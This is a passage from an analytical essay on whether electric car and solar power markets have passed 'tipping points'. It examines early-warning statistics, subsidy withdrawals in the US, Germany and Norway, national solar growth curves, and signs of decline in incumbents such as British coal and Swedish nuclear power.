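Global Tipping Points also reports a test on sales, which measure commitment better than advert views. The test used the market share of petrol and diesel cars from January 2009 to December 2019 in Britain, France, Germany, China and the United States. In the first four countries, that share fell gradually for years and then dropped abruptly in 2020. The United States had no abrupt drop.

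| Market | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance | Abrupt change in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Rose | Rose | Yes |
| France | Rose | Rose | Yes |
| China | Rose | Rose | Yes |
| Germany | No convincing rise | Not counted among the markets where both rose | Yes |
| United States | Did not rise | Did not rise | No |

This is a better design than the study of adverts because it includes a market that did not change abruptly. However, Britain, France and Germany were not independent cases, because they followed the same EU rules and bought cars from many of the same manufacturers. A common cause could have moved the statistics in all three. Five markets are also too few for a count of successes to show much.

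Eleven years of monthly data provide 132 values. Comparing the two halves of a record this long can reliably detect a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 only if it reaches a little over 0.8. The missing rise in Germany could therefore mean that the method failed, that stability fell too little for the data to show, or that Germany did not tip.

Jean-François Mercure and colleagues later developed this work into a paper in *Nature Communications*. They found that fluctuations in the market share of conventional cars grew larger and slower in the years before the pandemic, according to the University of Exeter's *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China*. They also point to falling sales of conventional cars from about 2019, a growing choice of electric models and a shrinking choice of conventional ones.

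The researchers also treat rapid growth as a sign of tipping. Sales of electric cars and plug-in hybrids doubled every year in China, every 1.3 years in the EU and every 1.7 years in the United States. But every Fisher–Pry takeover begins with steady doubling. In a market of constant size, a doubling time of 1.3 years corresponds to a takeover time of about eight years, and one of 1.7 years to about eleven. Sales also grew exponentially in the United States, where the researchers do not claim that the market tipped.

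Price is another sign, but it involves a different meaning of "tipping point". Global Tipping Points' *Improving passenger transport with the transition to electric vehicles* (2023) uses the term for the moment when an electric car costs no more to own than a petrol car. Buyers can then switch in large numbers, but if they would switch back when the prices reversed, no stable state has disappeared.

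### The jump in 2020

In January 2020, weeks before the pandemic reached Europe, the EU began to fine manufacturers whose new cars emitted more than 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average. It adjusted the limit for the weight of the cars and phased it in over one year. The fine was €95 per gram over the limit for every car sold. Britain was leaving the EU but still applied the rules that year.

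Suppose a manufacturer's petrol and diesel cars emit 105 grams on average. If it sells nothing else, it owes a fine of €950 on every car. Electric cars count as zero, so if one car in ten is electric, the average falls to 94.5 grams and the fine disappears. The manufacturer has a strong reason to sell about 10% electric cars, at a discount if necessary. It also has a reason to hold back some electric models until the rule takes effect.

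A rule like this could make the electric share jump even in a market with no tipping point, so the jump is poor evidence for the tipping point that the statistics are supposed to have predicted. The old market could still have been weakening throughout the 2010s before the rule pushed it past a tipping point. China was outside the European rules but had its own quotas for manufacturers, so the pandemic was not the only possible cause of the change there either.

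Ending the data in December 2019 was sensible because it kept both the rule and the pandemic out of the calculation. That date may still be too late, because conventional cars had already been losing share gradually for years. Ending each series when electric cars first passed 1% of sales would leave a shorter record, but it would show how much of the rise in variance came from the early takeover.

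### Is the shift irreversible?

The University of Exeter begins its release by calling the shift in Europe and China "irreversible". Mercure is more cautious in the same release, saying the shift would be "quite hard to reverse" and that governments should strengthen or at least maintain their policies so that costs keep falling and other countries can follow.

The electric share of new car sales in Britain has kept growing, but more slowly since 2023, which is not what a fixed critical mass implies. Boulton and colleagues quote Auto Trader figures of 0.7% in 2019 and 16.5% in 2023, so the log-odds rose by 0.83 a year. (The manufacturers' trade body put the 2019 share nearer 1.6%, which gives 0.62 a year.) From January to September 2026 the share was 26.2%, according to Il Messaggero's *Gran Bretagna* (2026), so the log-odds had risen by only about 0.2 a year since 2023. This was well short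 of the 33% that the government required of manufacturers for 2026, even with public grants and large discounts.

The United States came closer to the experiment that could distinguish a smooth takeover from one that tipped. Buyers could claim a tax credit of up to $7,500 until 30 September 2025, when the government abolished it. InsideEVs' *One Year Without EV Tax Credits* (2026) reports the research firm JD Power's estimates of what followed.

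| Month | Electric share of retail car sales |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 14% |
| October 2025 | 7.1% |
| November 2025 | 5% |
| December 2025 | Over 6% |
| May 2026 | Over 8% |
| September 2026 | 7.9% |

Measuring from the September peak exaggerates the fall because people hurried to buy before the deadline. Americans bought about 263,000 electric cars in the third quarter of 2026, 39.5% fewer than a year earlier, as AutoSpies reported in *The Tesla Numbers Are In* (2026). The third quarter of 2024 is a fairer comparison because it came before the rush. According to electrive.net's *USA* (2025), sales rose by 29.6% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, so third-quarter sales in 2026 were still about 22% below their 2024 level.

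After the credit ended, the share stopped falling within two months, recovered part of the loss and has since stayed near 8%. This does not fit a critical mass, above which the share should have kept growing without the credit and below which it should have shrunk towards zero. It is what one would expect if some buyers wanted an electric car at the full price and others only with the credit. However, petrol rose above $4 a gallon during 2026, and the share might have settled lower without that rise.

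Mercure and colleagues claim a tipping point only for Europe and China, so the result doesn't contradict them. It also agrees with the five-market test, in which the American statistics did not rise. But it shows that exponential growth can reverse when support ends.

American used-car sales moved the other way. In September 2026, electric cars reached a record 3.3% of the used market, while sales of new ones were 40.7% lower than a year before (UA.News, *Share of used electric vehicles in the US reaches record 3.3%*, 2026). More electric cars were coming back from leases, and their prices were falling. A rising used share can therefore reflect what people bought three years earlier, which is also a reason to interpret the British adverts cautiously.

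Germany is a more relevant test of the European claim. It ended its purchase subsidy in late 2023, and electric car sales fell by more than half within a month. They then recovered, and UA.News reported in *US electric vehicle market share rises to 6.1%* that German sales in August 2026 were the second highest on record. This recovery is not clear evidence of persistence, because the market had help from tighter EU emission limits in 2025 and a new German subsidy in 2026.

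A simpler reason to think the world will not return to the car market of 2010 is that manufacturers have learned to make good batteries cheaply, and they won't forget how if a subsidy ends. Such progress can make a takeover very hard to undo, even in a market that never had a threshold. The International Energy Agency expects electric cars to make up nearly 30% of new cars sold worldwide in 2026, according to newmobility.news' *The point of no return*.

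### Norway

Boulton and colleagues knew that their statistics could rise for other reasons, so they looked for independent evidence that a car market can tip. They found it in Norway, where electric cars made up 64.5% of new cars in 2021 and 98% in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Europa Press' *Noruega, a un paso de un nuevo récord de matriculaciones* (2026). The log-odds rose by about 0.66 a year, which implies a takeover time of less than seven years. But older cars take many years to wear out, so only 36.1% of the cars on Norwegian roads were electric in October 2026, according to Il Messaggero's *Norvegia, immatricolazioni elettriche record al 98,8%, quota marchi cinesi al 22,5%* (2026).

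Norway achieved this with very large tax advantages for electric cars. It charged heavy purchase taxes on petrol and diesel cars, and exempted electric cars from both these taxes and the 25% value-added tax (VAT). We would expect a fast takeover when a government makes the new technology much cheaper, whether or not the market has a critical mass.

The government has since begun withdrawing this support. In January 2023 it started charging VAT on the part of an electric car's price above 500,000 kroner, and in January 2026 it lowered that threshold to 300,000. The electric share kept rising after both changes, which is the best evidence in any car market that the new state can survive losing support.

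The timing of purchases shifted sharply. Norwegians registered 35,188 new cars in December 2025 and 2,218 in January 2026, according to MojaNorwegia's *Norway One Step Away from Another Record* (2026). A similar swing occurred three years earlier. An analyst who computed the variance of monthly electric sales would find a huge rise around these dates, even though almost every buyer had already switched to electric. Using electric cars' share of sales avoids most of this problem in Norway because nearly all new cars there are electric. It would not have avoided the problem in the United States, where the tax deadline affected only electric cars.

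The government has proposed lowering the threshold again in January 2027, to 150,000 kroner, which would cut the largest VAT saving on an electric car from 75,000 kroner to 37,500. But buyers of petrol cars would still pay VAT on the full price and heavier purchase taxes, so even this change would not show whether Norwegians would keep buying electric cars if petrol cars were the cheaper choice.

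## Solar and wind power, and the dispute over the term "tipping point"

Solar panels, like car batteries, have become much cheaper as manufacturers have made more of them. Lenton and colleagues believe solar power has already passed a worldwide tipping point. They cite a 2023 study by Femke Nijsse and colleagues, *The momentum of the solar energy transition*, which forecasts that solar will become the dominant source of electricity by 2050. Researchers who measure growth country by country expect a much smaller share. The two groups disagree partly about how fast solar will grow and partly about what "tipping point" means.

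### When cheaper panels create enough demand

A learning curve describes how costs fall with experience. Each doubling of cumulative production, Q, cuts the cost by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20, a common estimate for solar panels, then

cost = C₀(Q/Q₀)^(−0.32),

where C₀ is the cost when cumulative production was Q₀. World solar capacity grew from 0.4 GW in 1997 to 229 GW in 2015, according to Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes, in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*. That is about nine doublings, enough to cut the cost by 87%.

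Falling costs create a tipping point only if they bring in enough new buyers. Lenton and colleagues describe the strength of the whole feedback loop by a gain factor, which must reach 1 for a tipping point. Suppose a 1% fall in price raises the total capacity that buyers want by ε%. An extra 1% of production then cuts the price by 0.32% and raises the capacity they want by 0.32ε%, so the gain is 0.32ε.

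| Buyers' response to price, ε | Gain | After a subsidy adds 10% to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | Each further round of growth is smaller, and capacity ends up 31% higher |
| 3.1 | 1 | Each round is as large as the last |
| 4 | 1.29 | Each round is larger, until something else limits growth |

The same learning curve can therefore produce a tipping point or only triple the effect of a subsidy, depending on how strongly buyers respond to price. That response can weaken as solar spreads. Hansen and colleagues point out that panels in one region all produce power at the same hours, so each new solar farm lowers the midday price of electricity for the others. If the average price that solar farms earn drops from £50 to £30 per MWh, costs must fall by 40% to compensate, which takes another 2.3 doublings.

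It is also hard to tell how much of the fall in cost came from production experience. Solar capacity doubled about every two years between 1997 and 2015. If costs had fallen by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, such as advances in university laboratories, they would still have fallen by about 20% with each doubling. Production experience very probably did matter, but fitting a learning curve to past prices tends to attribute the whole decline to it.

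Local conditions can outweigh the world price of panels. The University of Exeter's press release on the Nijsse study, *World may have crossed solar power tipping point*, lists four barriers to solar power: unstable grids, lack of finance in poorer countries, supply chains and political resistance. Finance matters because nearly all of a solar farm's cost comes at the start. Suppose a farm costs £600 per kilowatt, and each kilowatt produces 1,500 kWh a year for 25 years. If investors want a 5% return, the electricity must sell for £28 per MWh. If they want 12%, it must sell for £51. Offsetting the difference would take more than two and a half further doublings of world production.

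Nijsse and colleagues used a model that Lenton and colleagues trace to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists developed for interacting species. In these equations, one competing technology can displace another abruptly, or the market can shift smoothly until both coexist. Lenton and colleagues call both outcomes tipping points. But in the smooth case, the market has only one stable state under any given conditions, as when a newcomer's advantage gradually turns positive. Even if solar dominates by 2050, that alone won't show that it crossed a threshold between two stable states.

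### Steady growth in each country

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, found that solar's share of a country's electricity usually stopped accelerating long before solar had a large part of the market. If cheaper panels were enough to make growth self-propelling, the share should have kept accelerating until that point. They fitted growth curves to the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95% of the world's electricity. At its fastest, onshore wind typically gained 0.8 percentage points of electricity supply a year, and solar gained 0.6.

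Some small countries did better. *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the researchers' summary for the Breakthrough Institute, gives peaks of 2.6 points for wind in Ireland and 1.8 for solar in Chile. Large countries rarely exceeded 1.5 points for wind or 1.1 for solar.

Cherp and colleagues found that solar and wind power did not grow faster in countries that started later, even though those countries could buy cheaper panels and turbines. This held after allowing for sunshine, income and fossil-fuel exports. They suggest that whatever had delayed these countries, such as weak institutions or opposition from fuel producers, also slowed growth afterwards. The finding counts against the idea that the world price of panels alone determines growth, but it doesn't rule out thresholds that differ from country to country.

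Cherp and colleagues thought that most of the countries whose growth they could measure had already passed their peak growth rate. Several members of the team have since revised that view. In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) divide national growth into an erratic start, a takeoff, a brief acceleration that ends when the technology supplies about 3% of electricity, and a long period of steady growth. The steady growth averages about 0.7 percentage points a year, with faster and slower spells that they call pulses.

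A companion paper, *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* by Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, describes the method in detail. The researchers used records from more than 200 countries. A program searched each record for years in which growth clearly steepened, and they took the earliest well-supported one as the takeoff. They fitted a logistic curve to the later data and refitted it with the record cut off at different years. If a curve that had seemed more than half complete later turned out to be less complete, they counted a new pulse.

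In Australia, China and Greece, wind or solar grew faster after the first pulse than during it. The researchers attribute many pulses to changes in policy, such as new subsidies, market rules or planning laws. An analyst who saw only the first pulse could mistake a cut in subsidies for the end of growth, or the next subsidy for a tipping point.

Steady growth fits neither a Fisher–Pry takeover nor a fixed critical mass. If the share rises by 0.7 percentage points every year, its log-odds rise more slowly each year.

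| Share of electricity | Yearly rise in log-odds | Takeover time this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.24 | 18 years |
| 10% | 0.08 | 56 years |
| 20% | 0.04 | 100 years |

The long lives of power stations explain only part of the slow growth in solar's share of electricity. Supporters of the tipping account rightly reply that, because existing stations last for decades, the share would change slowly even if every investor switched to solar tomorrow. But if stations last 30 years and demand is constant, owners replace about 3.3% of supply each year. A technology that gains 0.7 percentage points a year accounts for only about a fifth of that replacement.

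World solar growth can still accelerate when growth within each country is steady, because solar keeps taking off in more countries. Jakhmola and colleagues found that it had taken off in 90 countries by 2023. If solar's share of electricity rises by 0.7 percentage points a year in countries that together account for a tenth of the world's electricity, its world share rises by 0.07 points a year. Once those countries account for half the world's electricity, its world share rises by 0.35 points a year. The accelerating world total is therefore weak evidence of self-propelling growth within any one market.

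### What an erratic start does to the variance

Jakhmola and colleagues excluded the years before takeoff from their curves because early growth reflects failures, experiments and small niche projects, and bears little resemblance to later growth. An early-warning test has to rely on those early years.

It is difficult to identify where the period before takeoff ends. Half of the countries took off before solar reached 1% of their electricity, and a quarter before it reached 0.4%. Cutting every series at 1% would therefore include part of the takeoff in about half of the countries, and the bend in the curve would look like an early warning.

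The result also depends heavily on the choice of scale, as the world figures listed by Hansen and colleagues show. Jakhmola and colleagues date solar's worldwide takeoff to 2010, so the years up to 2009 belong to the erratic phase.

| World solar capacity | 1998–2003 | 2004–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of yearly additions around a straight-line trend | 0.011 GW² | 1.7 GW² |
| Standard deviation of the yearly growth rate | 16 percentage points | 14 percentage points |

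The additions varied more mainly because they were larger, so the roughly 150-fold rise in their variance is a weaker warning than it looks. Their growth rates fluctuated about as much as before. Both rows provide little evidence about stability, since each entry is calculated from only six values. The full record has only 13 values before 2010, far too few to test for autocorrelation.

Erratic growth can also hide a real change. Suppose solar farms open in a country randomly and independently, at first averaging one a year and later 25. The variance of the yearly number rises 25-fold, but the typical fluctuation, as a share of the average, falls from 100% to 20%. An analyst using raw numbers would report a warning, while one using percentages would report a calmer market. Either effect could hide a modest change in how fast the market recovers from shocks.

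Monthly data would provide more data points, but they would also show rushes to finish projects before subsidies expire, like the rushes before the tax deadlines for electric cars.

### A ceiling that solar soon passed

Hansen and colleagues underestimated future growth, the opposite mistake from seeing a tipping point in every surge. They fitted logistic curves to world wind and solar capacity up to 2015 and concluded that both were already approaching their limits. They estimated solar's ceiling at 314 to 397 GW (95% confidence interval). Adding the industry's forecasts for the next few years raised the estimate to between 665 and 851 GW.

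Solar passed 1,000 GW in 2022, according to the World Economic Forum's *These 4 charts show how solar energy is becoming a game-changer* (2023). That is two and a half times the top of the original range, and Jakhmola and colleagues found that global solar growth was still accelerating afterwards.

The forecast relied on a falling growth rate, which Hansen and colleagues treated as a clear sign of logistic growth. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate declines steadily to zero as capacity nears its ceiling. But the rate also declines if capacity grows by the same amount every year, with no ceiling. The world added 51 GW of solar in 2015. If it had added 51 GW every year after that, the growth rate would have dropped from 22% in 2016 to about 5% in 2030, when capacity would have reached 994 GW.

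The fitted curve also placed the fastest growth in 2013 or 2014, although additions in the paper's data were larger in 2015 than in either of those years. The narrow confidence interval did not make the estimated ceiling reliable, because it assumed that growth was logistic and did not allow for another pulse.

Hansen and colleagues had checked their approach by fitting the same curve to nuclear and hydroelectric power using only data from before 1985, and they predicted the eventual ceilings to within 20%. However, by their own estimates, both technologies had passed their fastest growth by then, so the data already showed some of the levelling off, which made them much easier cases than solar in 2015.

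Assuming that growth will stay exponential is no safer. Jakhmola and colleagues compared several methods using data up to 2015.

| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| Jakhmola and colleagues' model | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

Their own model learned from 13,000 simulated worlds, each with 150 countries where adoption took off at different times and grew in one or two pulses. It did best, but the researchers knew the outcome when they designed it, and for each technology they chose the version that best reproduced the past. Its forecasts for 2050 will be a fairer test. Its middle forecast is that solar will supply 21% of the world's electricity, with a 5% chance of more than about 47%. If solar becomes as dominant as Nijsse and colleagues expect, that middle forecast will have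 been far too low.

### What counts as a tipping point

Lenton and colleagues say a market has tipped only if change becomes self-propelling and, normally, the new technology spreads to most of the population. Fast growth alone is not enough. They look for evidence that this market or a similar one has tipped before, and for a clear chain of causes that could make it tip. They have high confidence only when both are present. They also say that matching the incumbent's price is not itself a tipping point, and they warn against "wishful thinking", citing nuclear power, which accelerated and then stagnated.

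These safeguards are sensible, but the first kind of evidence depends on classifying the earlier cases correctly. Lenton and colleagues count British coal and Norwegian electric cars as markets that tipped. If these were instead strong responses to taxes and subsidies, using them as precedents would repeat the error in the next market.

Geels and Ayoub (2023), in *A socio-technical transition perspective on positive tipping points in climate change mitigation*, describe a group of studies that treat the inflection point of the S-curve as the tipping point. In these studies, the inflection point is the stage when a product becomes affordable and moves from its niche to the mass market. Cherp and colleagues use the term in its mathematical sense, the moment of fastest growth, which is not a threshold. The first group would therefore welcome a report that a country had reached its inflection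 point as the start of rapid growth, while Cherp and colleagues would take the same report to mean that growth had stopped accelerating.

Geels and Ayoub prefer the term "tipping dynamics", meaning a period in which several feedbacks turn from holding a technology back to pushing it forward. They describe seven, including some that a learning curve leaves out. For example, a growing wind industry employs more people and gains political influence, which can win it stronger support and help it grow further. They found that the order of events varied. British offshore wind was built on a large scale before companies and politicians fully committed to it, whereas with electric cars the commitment came first. Their account of how technologies spread is more realistic but harder to test, because a period with seven interacting feedbacks has no single date at which to cut a time series.

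Other researchers object to the term itself. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, noted the term's "explosive popularity" and warned that its many uses hide differences between systems. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, doubt that a concept covering ocean currents, clean energy prices and food waste can explain much about any of them. They also argue that large social changes often build up over decades, so crediting them to a final push leaves out most of the history. They accept that work on positive tipping points may be valuable where it clarifies how quickly a society could change, as with electric cars.

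The best reply to these critics is a stricter definition, which Milkoreit and Lenton both helped to write. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues reserve the term for changes with self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. They exclude smartphones because adoption had strong feedbacks but no sharp threshold. They also accept that a threshold need not be a single number. For electric cars it depends on at least six conditions, including price, chargers and the cost of petrol, so a market with plenty of chargers could tip at a higher car price than one with few.

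That makes the concept more realistic but harder to refute, because a supporter can always say that one of the other conditions was missing if a market fails to tip at the expected price. Kopp and colleagues would rather have researchers state separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying. This works well for solar power, where growth is probably self-amplifying to some degree, the national records show no clear threshold, and nobody yet knows how well growth would persist without support.

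### Which disagreements are about facts

| Question | Fact or definition? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does cheaper solar bring in enough demand for the gain to exceed 1? | Fact | How demand responds when prices change for outside reasons, such as a new tariff |
| Will solar supply about a fifth of the world's electricity in 2050, or dominate it? | Fact | Growth over the next decade, especially in large countries |
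| Would growth continue without support? | Fact | What happens after governments withdraw it |
| Does a smooth takeover count as tipping? | Definition | Agreement among researchers |
| Is the inflection point the tipping point? | Definition | Agreement on which meaning of "inflection point" to use |
| Should one term cover both climate and society? | Mostly a choice of language | Studies of whether the term helps or confuses people |

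The definitions still matter for early-warning statistics, because they determine what a rise in variance or autocorrelation is supposed to predict. Lenton and colleagues expect both abrupt and smooth tipping to show a loss of stability beforehand. If both count as tipping, a rise before a smooth takeover is a success for the method, but under Abrams and colleagues' definition it is a false alarm.

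China may soon provide evidence on whether solar growth persists. Its solar growth set a record in 2024, and in 2025 it announced that it would replace fixed prices for renewable electricity with market prices. A lasting fall in new installations would suggest that the fixed prices had been driving much of the growth. A recovery in installations while solar farms earn less than before would be better evidence of self-propelling growth than the 2024 record, provided that no new subsidy has replaced the old one.

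## Signs of a weakening incumbent beyond the statistics

Installation figures and falling prices mainly show how a newcomer is doing. Transitions research, a branch of innovation studies, also examines the incumbent, using company accounts, laws and newspapers. Its main framework is the multi-level perspective, which Frank Geels applied to horses and cars.

The framework has two levels besides the niches in which early cars survived. The *regime* is the incumbent and the rules that support it. The *landscape* is the wider setting, such as wars and world oil prices, which neither the incumbent nor its challengers control. A transition happens when pressure from the landscape weakens the regime and a niche technology breaks through. In 1950s British energy, the regime included the mines, the miners' union, coal-fired power stations and the coal fire in most living rooms. Diesel trains and oil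 heating were still niche technologies, and cheap oil from the Middle East was part of the landscape.

The analyst has to choose what a regime includes, and that choice can change the result. By 2012 Britain had few coal mines left, but its power stations still burned a lot of imported coal. An analyst who treated mining and coal power as one regime would have expected coal power to end much earlier than it did.

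### How a regime weakens

Turnheim and Geels (2012), in *Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions*, call the decline of existing industries a neglected part of transitions research. In *The destabilisation of existing regimes*, they explain this decline by the interaction of outside pressures, the industry's responses and a gradual weakening of commitment. Commitment here means that firms and their backers are willing to keep putting money and political effort into a technology.

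The pressures can be economic, such as a cheaper rival, or social and political, such as a new pollution law. As they mount, the industry's performance falls. Managers at first deny anything is wrong and blame a mild winter or a recession. They then cut costs or improve the product, and if that fails, they begin to doubt that the technology has a future. Markard (2023), in *Discourses around decline*, summarises how the sequence looks from outside the industry: as pressures mount, the industry finds it harder to raise money and loses legitimacy, meaning the public no longer sees it as acceptable.

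Loss of commitment is probably the most informative sign, but it can come very late. Isoaho and Markard (2020) found that British coal-fired electricity declined within just a few years once the industry's resistance had collapsed.

### British coal mining, 1913 to 1997

Turnheim and Geels developed their account using the history of British coal mining, which they divide into two cases, 1913–1967 and 1967–1997. The figures below are rounded.

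| Year | Output (million tonnes) | Workers | Average fall in output per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 292 | 1.1 million | |
| 1957 | 227 | 700,000 | 0.6% |
| 1967 | 175 | 400,000 | 2.6% |
| 1983 | 119 | 200,000 | 2.4% |
| 1997 | 48 | Under 20,000 | 6.3% |

In 1913 about a third of Britain's coal left the country, as exports or as fuel for ships. Much of that trade disappeared after the First World War, as foreign mines expanded and ships switched to oil. Mine owners responded mainly by cutting wages, which led to the long stoppage of 1926, and later by agreeing to limit output. Both responses kept the old way of working, and most owners remained committed to coal.

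The Second World War then relieved the pressure. Coal was scarce, and after the government nationalised the mines in 1947, it wanted as much coal as they could produce. Pressure returned in the late 1950s, when oil became cheap and a law against smoke restricted coal fires in cities. According to *Fighting for the soul of coal*, Britain had no clear energy policy until 1967. In that year's policy paper, the government planned for a much smaller coal industry. Chapman (1999) argues in *The policy processes and the decline of the British deep-mined coal industry* that economists in the ministry had taken control of fuel policy by then.

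Political support for coal returned within seven years. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, and the government's 1974 *Plan for Coal* promised large investments in new mines. After 1979, Conservative governments pursued what Chapman calls the "Market Solution". The miners lost their year-long strike in 1985, and in the 1990s the newly privatised electricity companies built gas plants.

The most useful lesson for anyone looking for a warning is the "ebb and flow" of outside pressures that Turnheim and Geels describe. *Long Waves in Energy History* similarly describes rival political coalitions that each had successes and setbacks for four decades, until the mid-1980s. An analyst who relied on political support would have issued a warning in 1967 and withdrawn it in 1974, ten years before the strike.

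Some signs depend on who owns the industry. A private company that loses faith in coal can buy an oil business. The National Coal Board existed to mine coal, so after 1947 an analyst had to look for loss of commitment in government budgets instead.

### Which signs to look for

The table turns this account into a checklist. The order is only a rough guide, since signs can appear together or disappear again.

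| Sign | Where to find it | When it tends to appear | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper rivals, new laws or public complaints | Price lists, parliamentary records, newspapers | First | A temporary shock, such as a war |
| Falling profits | Company accounts | Early, while managers still blame bad luck | A recession |
| Lobbying and small improvements | Submissions to government, patents | Once denial has stopped working | Healthy industries do both |
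| Hedging, as firms put money into other technologies | Research budgets, takeovers | Middle | Ordinary diversification |
| Loss of public legitimacy and political support | Opinion polls, party manifestos, state budgets | Middle or late | A change of government |
| Too little investment to replace old equipment | Company accounts | Late | High interest rates |
| Firms leaving the industry | Closures and sales of businesses | Last | One badly run firm |

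An analyst should read profits and investment together. Suppose a company owns £1 billion of equipment that lasts 20 years, so it must spend about £50 million a year to replace what wears out. If it spends only £20 million, it keeps an extra £30 million in cash each year and may look healthier than before, even though its managers have stopped preparing for the future.

Hedging is also hard to interpret, because an incumbent's research spending can be a way to defend the old technology. Hudson's *DILC Phase 3 Political debates, controversies and defensive hedging* quotes Geels and Penna's observation that firms may fund small innovations partly to argue that regulation is unnecessary. Even genuine doubts can come too early to show when the technology will be replaced, as with Kodak's 1981 study of digital photography.

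*Phases of fossil fuel decline* (Nacke, Cherp and Jewell, 2022) describes a simpler scheme with three phases, illustrated with coal in South Africa, the United States and the Netherlands. In the first phase, the technology is locked in. In the second, its use falls, firms struggle or leave, and affected companies and workers may force the government to retreat. In the third, the technology has gone, and the main danger is that the region that relied on it never recovers. The scheme is more useful for choosing policies than for early warning, because the decline has already begun by the second phase. But its emphasis on backlash helps explain why political support for coal could return.

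### The RIFS proposal

The Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS) in Potsdam has tried to use such signs before the outcome is known. In *Anticipating socio-technical tipping points* (2024), Mey, Mangalagiu and Lilliestam accept that it may be impossible to observe a whole system's tipping point in advance. They propose watching the system's parts, because these change at different times.

One method for judging whether a system has tipped divides it into seven parts: the technology's performance, its market share, regulations, political coalitions, what the public considers normal, infrastructure, and the supply chain. For each part, the analyst answers questions such as "Can the industry survive without policy support?" and then marks the part as tipped or not tipped. The analyst counts the whole system as tipped only when every part has tipped.

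| Case | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars, Norway, 2023 | 82.4% of new cars; chargers still scarce in places; no car industry of its own | Close to tipping |
| Electric cars, Germany, 2023 | About 18% of new cars; the share of people who would consider buying one fell from 24% to 17% in a year | After 2035 |
| Solar power, Germany, 2000 | Popular, but expensive and almost absent from the grid | Not in sight |
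| Solar power, Germany, 2022 | 67 GW installed, often cheaper than new coal plants; power lines built too slowly | Within the next decade |

This approach identifies what is holding a change back, which variance and autocorrelation cannot do. A German minister can learn from it that cheaper batteries won't be enough if buyers distrust electric cars and there are too few chargers. Mey and colleagues also found that technology changed fastest in their cases, and norms and politics slowest.

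But the rule that every part must tip is too strict. Cars had all but replaced horses on American roads by 1930, when fewer than half of them had a hard surface. An analyst who marked infrastructure as "not tipped" would have concluded that the car had not yet replaced the horse. Under this rule, small errors in judging the parts also compound. If the analyst judges each of the seven parts correctly nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance of recognising a system in which all seven have tipped is 0.9⁷, or 48%.

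German solar power also casts doubt on whether every part is necessary. The country's solar industry employed more than 150,000 people in 2011 and then shrank drastically. Mey and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the tipping point was out of reach, but Germany's installed solar capacity more than doubled between 2011 and 2022, largely with imported panels.

Mey and colleagues also waver on Norway. They write that every part of the system there has entered a reinforcing feedback that makes the change difficult to reverse, but later that the system may still fall back. Their price comparison partly explains the uncertainty. An electric Volkswagen Golf cost 50% more than the petrol version to import in 2022 but slightly less after Norwegian taxes, so it was competitive only because of the government's tax policy.

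### Two meanings of "loss of resilience"

Early-warning statistics and transitions research are both meant to detect an incumbent's loss of resilience. In early-warning statistics, resilience means how quickly a system recovers from a small shock, but in transitions research it's closer to how large a shock an incumbent can survive.

A company's reserves and the speed at which its sales recover can change independently. Suppose a mining company has £500 million in reserves, and its sales return to normal within a month of a mild spell in winter. It could survive losses of £100 million a year for five years. If it spends £400 million on a failed mine, it could survive them for only one year. Its customers would still buy more coal as soon as the weather turned cold, so the autocorrelation of its sales would stay the same.

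In Wissel's picture of a valley, the statistics measure how steep the sides are near the bottom. Money, allies and public support are more like the height of the ridge. In his model the valley flattens as the ridge sinks, so the steepness of the sides indicates the height of the ridge. Nobody has shown that an industry's sales and its political support are linked in the same way.

| | Variance and autocorrelation | Signs of regime destabilisation |
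|---|---|---|
| What they can detect | Slower recovery from small shocks | Weaker finances, support or commitment |
| What they need | Often hundreds of comparable observations | Accounts, laws and other dated records |
| Typical false alarm | The shocks, or the newcomer's share, grow | A recession or a hostile government that later passes |
| Typical missed warning | A sudden push, or too few observations | Managers hide their doubts, or the state keeps paying |
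| Main danger in the analysis | Choosing the settings after seeing the results | Choosing the evidence after learning the outcome |

Annual accounts and laws can show signs of destabilisation even when a data series is too short for statistics. These signs can also appear when a rival gradually becomes cheaper and no threshold exists. They are therefore more widely useful than the statistics as warnings of decline, but they can't show whether the decline will be smooth or abrupt.

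### Are the signs visible only in hindsight?

Historians who know that an industry collapsed can nearly always find a worried memo or a hostile law from ten years earlier. Industries that survived left similar documents, but fewer people look for them. Winskel urges energy researchers to be sceptical of uniform stories about change and to pay more attention to continuity. Pearson (2016) adds that incumbents may improve under pressure, so forecasts that ignore their response can overestimate how far a newcomer will spread.

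Swedish nuclear power is a good test because it came under intense pressure and later regained political support. In 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, Sweden held a referendum in which every option would eventually end nuclear power. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date. Soon after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Sweden passed a law that banned even drawing up plans for a new reactor.

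An analyst using the checklist in 1988 would have found that Swedish nuclear power had lost legitimacy and political support and had no prospect of new plants. Yet in 2010 ten of the twelve reactors were still running, and parliament voted to allow replacements for them. If Sweden had instead closed its last reactor that year, historians would probably call the referendum the obvious turning point.

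Investment would have been a better guide than politics for most of this period. Nuclear power was profitable, no cheap replacement was available, and in the 2000s the owners spent heavily to raise the output of the remaining reactors. But investment was also partly misleading. In 2015 the owners decided to close four reactors early because electricity prices were low and a tax on nuclear capacity was high. The government elected in 2022 supports building new reactors.

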